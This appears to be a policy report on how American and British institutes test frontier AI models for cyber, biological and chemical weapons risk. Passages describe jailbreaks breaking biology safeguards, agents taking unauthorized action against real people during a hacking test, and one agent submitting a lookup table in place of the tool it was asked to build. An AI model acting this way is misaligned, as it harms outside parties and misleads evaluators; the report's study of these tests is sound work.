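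Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI tests models in a simple setup with a fixed budget, rather than in the coding products developers train them for. The setup could lower scores for models from both countries, so its effect on the measured lag is unclear. This is a more serious problem for weapons risk, because attackers will use whichever setup works best, and a test that misses some of a model's ability makes the model look safer than it is. Brand thinks the true gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

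CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded the others because they did much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. The comparison covered only tasks that both models had solved. A buyer who cares about failed attempts, or who would pay more for a better model, would need a different comparison.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average. Brand and Lambert read Epoch's data as showing a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is six to seven months behind in hacking alone.

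| Estimate | Models compared | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | Five subjects | About 8 |
| DeepSeek, reported by Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 and best models | General | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and its nearest American equal | Four subjects | About 6 |
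| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and its nearest American equal | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, because Epoch AI separates models by openness and CAISI by country, although the leading open models in 2026 were Chinese. The uncertainty can also be large. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes Epoch's scores for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

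Observers also disagree about whether the American lead is growing. CAISI's May chart showed it growing, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's overall estimate of the lead fell from eight months in May to six in July, but this doesn't settle the question because the two figures come from different sets of tests. By July, CAISI had added ExploitBench and no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks.

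### What changed after 2025

CAISI covered different subjects each time. The table shows what it reported in the 2025 DeepSeek comparison and the three later evaluations.

| Subject | DeepSeek 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Malicious requests | Yes | No | No | Yes, with biology separate |
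| Political censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Downloads | Yes | Yes | No | No |

CAISI's 2025 announcement included a statement in which Lutnick praised "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". CAISI included no such statement on its pages about V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, where it reported some results that favor the Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI also qualified its main conclusions with "probably", which Lutnick had not done.

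The tone changed more than the framing. CAISI still chose Chinese models and drew separate trend lines for the United States and China. But in its main finding about GLM-5.2, it ranked the model among open-weight models from all countries, and it described risks from any user in its safeguard tests. An actor-neutral institute could have published most of the GLM-5.2 assessment with different labels on the charts. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

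Z.ai soon followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By November, NIST had identified Z.ai's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China.

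## How the United States tests American models

CAISI chose to evaluate Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models because they were Chinese. It can test unreleased American models only when their developers agree, and several of the largest developers have agreed. Neither those tests nor the newer federal program for measuring how well models can hack requires a rival state as a reference point. Concern about rivals still affects how much time testers get and who may use a model afterwards.

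### CAISI's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

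On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. NIST lists several uses for the test results, including helping developers voluntarily improve their products and giving the government a clear understanding of international AI competition. Product improvements could protect against misuse by people of any nationality, so the same results can serve both an actor-neutral purpose and an adversary-centered one.

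Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The old link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately gave a reason. But the government continued to test unreleased models. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

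The center's leadership was unstable too. In April the White House had removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Chris Fall was director by the May announcement, but by November the center again had no permanent director.

CAISI gets some of its weapons expertise from other agencies through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group it set up before it was renamed. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories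 that design American nuclear weapons, so its experts can judge answers that a civilian measurement agency couldn't. Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and the agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

### What the public knows about chemical, biological and nuclear tests

CAISI's agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. NIST's May announcement gave the number of evaluations but did not break it down by type of weapon or report any scores. It therefore doesn't show whether an American model came close to giving dangerous help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

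CAISI included American models for comparison in its biology safeguard test of GLM-5.2. The test didn't check the accuracy of the answers, so it provides very little evidence of what the models know.

Developers publish results from some weapons-risk tests in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. A system card can include findings from outside testers, but the developer decides what to include. Developers can also publish results from tests more demanding than counting how often a model refuses, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025.

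### The executive order of June 2026

The executive order of June 2, 2026 created a separate program, for hacking ability alone. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set it up, in consultation with NIST and others. The process has four steps:

1. The agencies build classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models meet it. Such a model is a "covered frontier model".
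3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can better protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

The order rules out any mandatory license or approval for new models, so a developer can refuse to hand over a model but can't refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA would apply the designation using a benchmark developers can't see or contest, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

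The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) mistakenly describes them as the 30 days before release to the public, and Breaking Defense makes a similar error, referring to 30 days before publication.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on September 1 and to everyone else on October 15. Under the order, the government could get it as early as August 2, which is

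30 + 44 = 74 days

before the public does. Under the mistaken reading, the government wouldn't get it until September 15, two weeks after the banks. The order doesn't guarantee those 74 days, however. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could take part and offer three. The order also sets no minimum time between release to partners and release to the public. If a developer skips the partners altogether, the two readings come to much the same thing.

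Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Competition with China thus reduced the time for testing American models, even though the test has nothing to do with China.

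Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, would prefer longer access. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of staff comments, Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Thirty days may be enough to run a set of hacking challenges, but it would leave very little time for an uplift study in biology, which needs participants and laboratory work.

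### Why only hacking?

A model that could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model under the order. Bearman calls the focus on cyber understandable but wants the designation to also account for CBRN capabilities and the ability to automate AI research. Bearman warns that the government may otherwise not notice other dangers until they have materialized. Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, wants the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never intend to release.

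OpenAI also took a broader view of the risks. On the day Trump signed the order, it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which names both biological misuse and cyber offense as threats to national security.

The best argument for a cyber-only program is that early access is unusually useful in cybersecurity. A bank can use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers get the same model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. Early access to a model that is good at virology would do much less to help hospitals protect their patients, because nobody can fix the weaknesses of the human immune system in 30 days.

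This is a good reason to treat biology differently after a test, but not to leave it out of the test, because a developer that learns of a biological danger before release can strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. CAISI can still look for such dangers under its own agreements, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the center to also play a meaningful part in the new reviews. But the order doesn't create a threshold or a designation for biological, chemical or nuclear risks, so a worrying result from CAISI wouldn't lead to any particular next step.

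OpenAI's proposal would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American research group, pointed out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI finishing evaluations on time, which would probably be difficult with its small budget.

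### How the government has carried out the order

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

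Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the review, citing people briefed on the meetings. A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though neither term is clearly defined. "National security risks" could in principle include biological weapons. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs. Officials from several agencies would take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials asked companies for models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions. Officials learn more about the product people will use by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer has less time to fix anything.

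The framework excludes open-weight models. On the day companies learned this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He argued that traditional regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

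For weapons risks, this exclusion seems backwards. A developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model after release, but not an open-weight one that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models. The administration's reasons appear to be economic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought it was more afraid of a few companies dominating closed AI than of competition from Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Voluntary testing could have covered American open-weight models, though it would do little about Chinese ones, because their developers have no reason to seek Washington's goodwill.

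By late August the program was still not clearly in operation. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to leading developers, but didn't name them or disclose whether any had given the NSA access to an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) also relays a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, using it to test the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

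Those experiments are adversary-centered in a way that CAISI's published work is not, because the model is American and the named rivals are the potential targets. The NSA also has two interests in the results, since a model that scores high on hacking is both more dangerous to release and more useful to the agency.

### What the Super Intelligence Force changes

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced a voluntary accord with six AI companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Five days later, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay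 Clayton*), as well as the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

The force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is also meant to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Trump said he aims to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press. The news agency reports no change to the weapons risks that agencies test for or to the NSA director's power to designate models.

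The effect on testing could come later, through the accord. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force is supposed to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could make testing more consistent between companies. It could also let developers write the standards for their own models, and government testers might be too few or too busy to check them. The task force also puts an intelligence chief in charge of coordinating AI policy, while the White House was reportedly planning to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices.

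### Secret tests and public ones

In June, soon after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in mid-July, so the pause either ended within weeks or didn't apply to Chinese models.

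Secrecy has advantages for weapons tests. If testers publish their questions, developers can train models on them, and malicious users get a list of useful things to ask. Experts' grades of a model's answers can also be sensitive. If a model gives three designs for part of a nuclear weapon and a government expert marks the second one correct, anyone who sees the grade knows which design to build. The NSA could also use its knowledge of real attacks to write better hacking tests, but only if the tests stay classified.

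Senator Ted Budd accepted part of this argument in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible so that other researchers could build on its findings. He also praised CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. The same reasoning applies to American systems, which far more American businesses use.

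Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centers that already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The added step would take time, a drawback in a 30-day review, but it would let experts challenge the test while keeping it secret.

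Davis Wright Tremaine is concerned that officials could widen or narrow the program without telling anyone. According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" should not be used to regulate such an important technology. Companies that weren't invited to the August meetings couldn't find out what the rules were.

Government testing can also create a security risk, because federal systems that hold unreleased models and details of how they work would attract foreign spies. Several federal officials have publicly questioned early access for this reason, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. This risk is a reason to store models carefully or leave them on the developer's computers, but it doesn't justify hiding the test results.

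Most of the case for secrecy concerns the test questions, the answers and the scores on individual answers. Officials could keep all of those classified and still publish which weapons they tested for, what kind of user they had in mind, how long they had for testing and whether the model crossed the threshold. Attackers might learn from a bare verdict which model to try, but they can already guess that the newest models are among the best at hacking. Unless officials publish these details, outsiders can't tell whether the American tests are actor-neutral or only appear to be.

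### Neutral tests and national responses

The public rules suggest that the tests themselves are mostly neutral:

| Question | CAISI's agreements | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Whose model do the testers examine? | Those of American developers that agree | Any developer's in the order, but only closed models in the reported framework |
| Whose misuse do they fear? | No country named | No country named in the rules for testing |
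| What do they compare the result with? | Not public | A classified threshold |
| What do they use the result for? | Better safeguards, and tracking international competition | Early access for defenders |

A fixed threshold is the actor-neutral kind of comparison, even if officials also treat the results as a preview of what adversaries will have.

Nationality matters more in what the government does after testing. In June 2026 it placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company worked with officials to strengthen their security, Forlini reported in Fortune. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions, according to Defense One.

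A rule of this kind treats users in the United States differently from users abroad. The choice of trusted partners may do the same. Nobody outside the program knows whether foreign governments can qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If they can't, a British hospital will have to wait for the public release of a model that an American hospital has had for weeks, although the same attackers may threaten both.

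The government's approach also depends on the developer's nationality. It offers to cooperate with developers of American closed models before release. According to Axios, officials have considered restricting American companies' access to Chinese open models, making companies that host them liable for security breaches, and issuing a warning against using them.

Other responses apply to everyone. Stronger safeguards hinder an American criminal as much as a foreign one, and neither can exploit a flaw that has been repaired. The June order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

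Prosecution also provides one of the better arguments for sorting users by nationality. American police can arrest a hacker in Ohio but usually not one in Pyongyang, so the government has fewer ways to deter the one in Pyongyang once the model is released. But this depends on where people live rather than their citizenship. A Canadian in Chicago is about as easy to arrest as an American there, and an American in Moscow is much harder to arrest.

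## What British and joint international tests measured

UK AISI sorts the people who might misuse a model by skill, not by where they live. In its published chemical and biological results, it compares models with scientists, or compares beginners who have a model with beginners who have only the internet. Most of these results come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers models released up to October 2025. Two biology studies followed in October 2026.

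### Models compared with scientists

The AI Security Institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Some ask what to do when an experiment goes wrong. A separate test adds pictures, because a beginner may not know how to describe a problem.

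The scientists found the questions hard. The table gives their scores and the date when a model first did better.

| Test | Scientists' score | First model to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting, biology | 44% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting, chemistry | 38% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting with pictures (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 |

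By late 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the scientists on the biology questions. That is a relative figure, so the models' own score was about

38% × 1.6 ≈ 61%.

The best troubleshooting score was a little over 80 percent, almost 90 percent higher than the baseline of 44 percent. The institute usually asked each model the same question ten times, or 20 times for picture questions, which reduces the effect of chance. But other AI models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute was still working on how to check such graders.

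The baseline is also less demanding than "PhD-level expert" suggests, because it includes people with equivalent experience. One of the institute's examples is four or more years in biosecurity policy, which needn't involve laboratory work. A weapons program would also employ a team, and ten specialists who divide up the questions should do much better than one scientist answering them all. A model that beats the baseline outperforms a typical scientist across a broad range of subjects, but it may still do worse than the right specialist on the one step that matters.

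The institute also asked models to write laboratory protocols. AI graders scored them out of ten, and a score below five meant that something essential was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then checked the scores by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory, which gives much stronger evidence than another model's score.

Models did worse when they had to complete a longer design task alone. They could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to put a whole design together in the right order.

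### Non-experts who wrote protocols

The institute also ran a study to measure what a person gains from using a model, which the results above do not show. People without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure, with one group using advanced models and the other using only the internet. The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

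Unless success is rare in both groups, a ratio of odds is a good deal larger than a ratio of success rates, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean succeeding almost five times as often. The table shows what 4.7 times the odds would mean for three invented success rates in the internet group.

| Internet only | With a model | How many times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
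| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

If 20 percent of the internet group succeeded, the confidence interval would put the other group's success rate anywhere from 41 to 66 percent. Even 41 percent would be a large gain, so the finding that models helped seems solid, though how much they helped is much less certain.

The outcome was a written protocol. The participants wrote feasible ones but were not asked to carry them out. Someone who can write a feasible protocol with a model's help may still contaminate the samples or misread an instrument.

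### Novices in the laboratory

The institute has also studied novices working in a laboratory. It reported that they could succeed at hard tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It described these studies as internal and said it hoped to release more results.

Of the published findings, this is the weakest evidence of uplift, because the institute's short account doesn't compare these novices with others who lacked a model. The link between use and success is also hard to interpret. The model's advice may have helped, or diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work. For example, someone who gives up after an hour will send few messages and finish nothing, however good the model is.

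In 2025 the private research organization Active Site ran a laboratory study in which models did not improve novices' results. The usual explanation for such a failure is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the feel for the work that people get only by doing it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice, and that models' advice of this kind had become more accurate by 2026.

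The 2025 study found no uplift, but that result may already be out of date. Some of the trouble came from bad advice, which a better chatbot could correct. A new study could find uplift, or it could find that a lack of tacit knowledge still stops most beginners even when the advice is right. Asking newer models more questions can't settle this, because the answer depends on what people do with the advice.

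The British and private results are compatible. Models can help people write a plan without helping them carry it out, and some novices with a model can succeed at a hard task even if a similar number would have succeeded without one.

### How long the safeguards held

The institute has also measured how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards on biological requests. In a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, a skilled tester needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the first, while testers needed more than seven hours to get past the second and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the useful comparison between systems is how much time and skill a jailbreak takes.

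The expert time needed to break a safeguard is a better measure than the refusal rate after one standard attack, because it gives some idea of whom the safeguard would stop. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break would probably stop most casual misusers, but a government could assign a whole team for a month. Like CAISI, the institute warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate.

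### Hacking tests and the missing user

In hacking, UK AISI mostly measures what a model does alone. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience. Two years later, the best models averaged 50 percent. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require a person to have more than ten years of experience. Models had more trouble with long attacks. On a simulated network, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. In 2026, according to UK AISI's summaries of its own work, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

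Such tests need no human participants, and the more of an attack a model can carry out alone, the less the attacker's skill matters. But testers still make choices that imply a certain kind of attacker, such as how much computing to allow and what software to use around the model. UK AISI found that standard tests cap how much computing an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. The institute's testers also spent two weeks improving the software around one model, which raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13 percent as much text to match the older version's performance.

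A cheap test therefore approximates a hobbyist's resources more closely than those of a state hacking unit, which can pay for more computing and has staff who could do those two weeks of work.

One incident in 2026 fits neither framing. During a routine hacking test, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Nobody was trying to misuse the model, so the testers could not have anticipated the danger by looking more closely at who its users were or where they lived. The institute has since changed its security arrangements for such tests.

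### Can a coding agent rebuild a biological tool?

Besides general chatbots, scientists use specialized AI models that design proteins or predict how a change to a protein will affect it. Some developers keep these models closed, partly to protect their business and partly to limit misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American biosecurity group SecureBio, tested whether a coding agent could get around this by building its own version of a closed model.

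The researchers chose three tools: an unnamed closed one that designs molecules, and two open ones that design proteins, ProteinMPNN and the more complex RFdiffusion3. An agent got the training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip, and either the full scientific paper or only its abstract. It had no internet access. Each of four agents made three attempts at each tool under both conditions, which comes to

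4 agents × 3 tools × 2 conditions × 3 attempts = 72 attempts.

The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one function, as a percentage of the original's score. The table gives the averages for agents that had the full paper.

| Agent | Weights | Molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 (did not build the tool) |
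| Kimi K3 | Open | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Open | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

The agents matched the simplest tool and came close to the second, at an average cost of about $13 and $19 per attempt. A score above 100 doesn't mean the agent built a better tool, because the agent worked toward one measure, while the original developers wanted a tool that was useful in many ways.

No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to, but it had submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a model that designs new ones. The best attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60 percent, with designs that almost entirely lacked one of the two common building patterns in natural proteins. The time limit may partly explain these failures, since the original developers' training code also scored zero after 12 hours on the same chip.

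The agents may also have memorized some of the answers. An AI judge found signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. The result for the closed tool is better evidence of the agents' ability, because its code was never public and the judge flagged only three attempts at it. But the test for that tool checked whether the molecules were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may have no effect of interest in a living body.

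Keeping a tool's code secret protects it less than it used to, whatever the user's nationality. A customer refused access in Moscow or Manchester could ask an agent to rebuild part of the tool from the published paper. Two of the four agents have open weights, so their developers could not stop this by closing an account. Withholding the paper's details would not have helped much either. The agents averaged 84.5 percent on ProteinMPNN with only the abstract, compared with 92.2 percent with the whole paper.

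The change is probably larger for small groups than for governments. Muthupandiyan and colleagues point out that dozens of academics were needed to rebuild AlphaFold2, a tool that predicts protein structures. A state with good universities could already assemble such a team, but a few people with modest skills could not. Either would still need the training data, which the researchers supplied, and would have to make and test whatever the tool designed.

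### Does removing dangerous data work?

Users can train the refusals out of an open model, so some developers of biological models have instead left viral data out of training to try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used this filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

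In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from UK AISI, Oxford and elsewhere trained versions of one open model family, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins. They used five model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested how well each version could predict properties of viral and other proteins.

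The filter was selective. It made the models worse on viral proteins and left them about as good on the rest. It also worked better on larger models. One test measured how well a model predicts the effects of mutations, using a correlation with laboratory results. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the unfiltered version's correlation on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered version's by only 0.071. The filtered version therefore got

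0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36 percent

of the benefit of greater size. On other proteins it got 99 percent.

But when the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing data, the lost ability came back almost completely. Even for the largest model, this took at most about 20 hours on one advanced chip, or less than $80. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, though most of it is public for this kind of model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

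These results come from one family of models, with a single training run for each version. Most of the loss at the largest size came from one family of viruses, so an average may be a poor guide to the result for any particular virus. The tests measure prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet converts such scores into a risk of harm.

Filtering is about as actor-neutral as a safeguard can be, because everyone downloads the same weakened model and the developer doesn't have to know who a user is. Undoing the filtering is nearly as neutral, since the price would stop hardly anyone who had the data and the skill. Coding agents may now supply some of that skill. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could help people modify biological models as well as build them.

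Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. This could work better, but somebody would have to decide which laboratories can have the data, a decision that filtering avoids. It is hard to imagine a government making that decision without considering where a laboratory is and who funds it.

### The international network's exercises

In its joint exercises, the network has tried to improve the tests more than to rate the danger of particular models. In July 2025 members worked on methods for testing agents, and UK AISI's summary lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats as subjects. Of these, only cybersecurity bears on weapons, and the summary doesn't mention chemical or biological ones. According to UK AISI, members again raised problems in testing agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

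| Joint work | Main subject | Weapons among the listed subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise on agents, July 2025 | How to test agents | Cybersecurity only |
| Key practices and open questions, February 2026 | Methods | No |
| Guide to automated evaluation, July 2026 | Methods | No |

That choice of subjects makes cooperation easier. Singapore and Kenya can share findings on how an agent leaks a customer's address without revealing anything dangerous. A joint test on pathogens would require members to share questions and answers that most of them keep secret even from their own public.

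The list of key practices and open questions is indirectly relevant to weapons, because members left open whether every evaluation needs a risk model. A risk model for a biological test would have to describe a person with some amount of training, money and equipment. As long as risk models remain optional, testers can publish a score without describing such a person.

The network's members want tests in several languages. Of the network's methods, these come closest to testing by nationality, but language only loosely indicates nationality. If a model's safeguards fail in Korean, they fail for people using Korean in Seoul, Pyongyang and Los Angeles.

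### How the choice of participants limits a neutral test

UK AISI's chemical and biological tests are neutral in that they name no country and each could be run on a Chinese or an American model. The institute is less neutral about who sees the results. It shares its chemical and biological findings with leading AI companies, British officials and "allied governments", according to UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

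The choice of participants is a more important limit. The protocol study recruited non-experts, the laboratory studies recruited novices, and the picture questions imitate what a novice would ask. These choices suggest whose misuse the testers fear, though the testers never stated it. A malicious novice could come from any country, but a study of novices is designed to detect the danger from individuals and small groups. A government worried about a rival's weapons laboratory would have recruited different people.

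There are good reasons to choose novices. They are easy to find, and far more people lack a biology degree than have one, so a model that helps beginners could greatly increase the number of people able to do harm. A study of novices also has more room to find an effect. Suppose that 20 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone and 90 percent of experienced staff do, and that a model multiplies the odds of success by 4.7 for both groups. The novices rise from 20 to 54 percent. For the staff,

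odds without the model = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

odds with the model = 9 × 4.7 = 42.3

success rate with the model = 42.3 / 43.3 ≈ 98 percent.

The novices gain 34 percentage points and the staff only 8, although the ratio is the same. The ratio could also differ, because the staff may already know everything the model told the novices and would then gain nothing.

A state weapons program might gain mainly speed or volume from AI, and a count of successes would miss that gain. Righetti and colleagues describe an older division in biosecurity, in which chatbots "raise the floor" for novices and biological tools "raise the ceiling" for experts. Novice studies measure the first effect. The study of coding agents comes closer to measuring the second, since a well-staffed laboratory would want to build new research tools.

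A study of novices still provides some information about a state program. If a model guides beginners through a difficult procedure, its advice must be fairly accurate, and accurate advice could also help a program that is short of trained people. A poor country just starting a program may have a few capable scientists and many inexperienced technicians. Those technicians would resemble the study's participants more than the staff of an old, well-funded program would.

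A finding of no uplift is harder to apply to other users. The novices in the Active Site study often got wrong advice and presumably couldn't tell. An experienced scientist might have spotted the errors and found the rest of the advice moderately useful.

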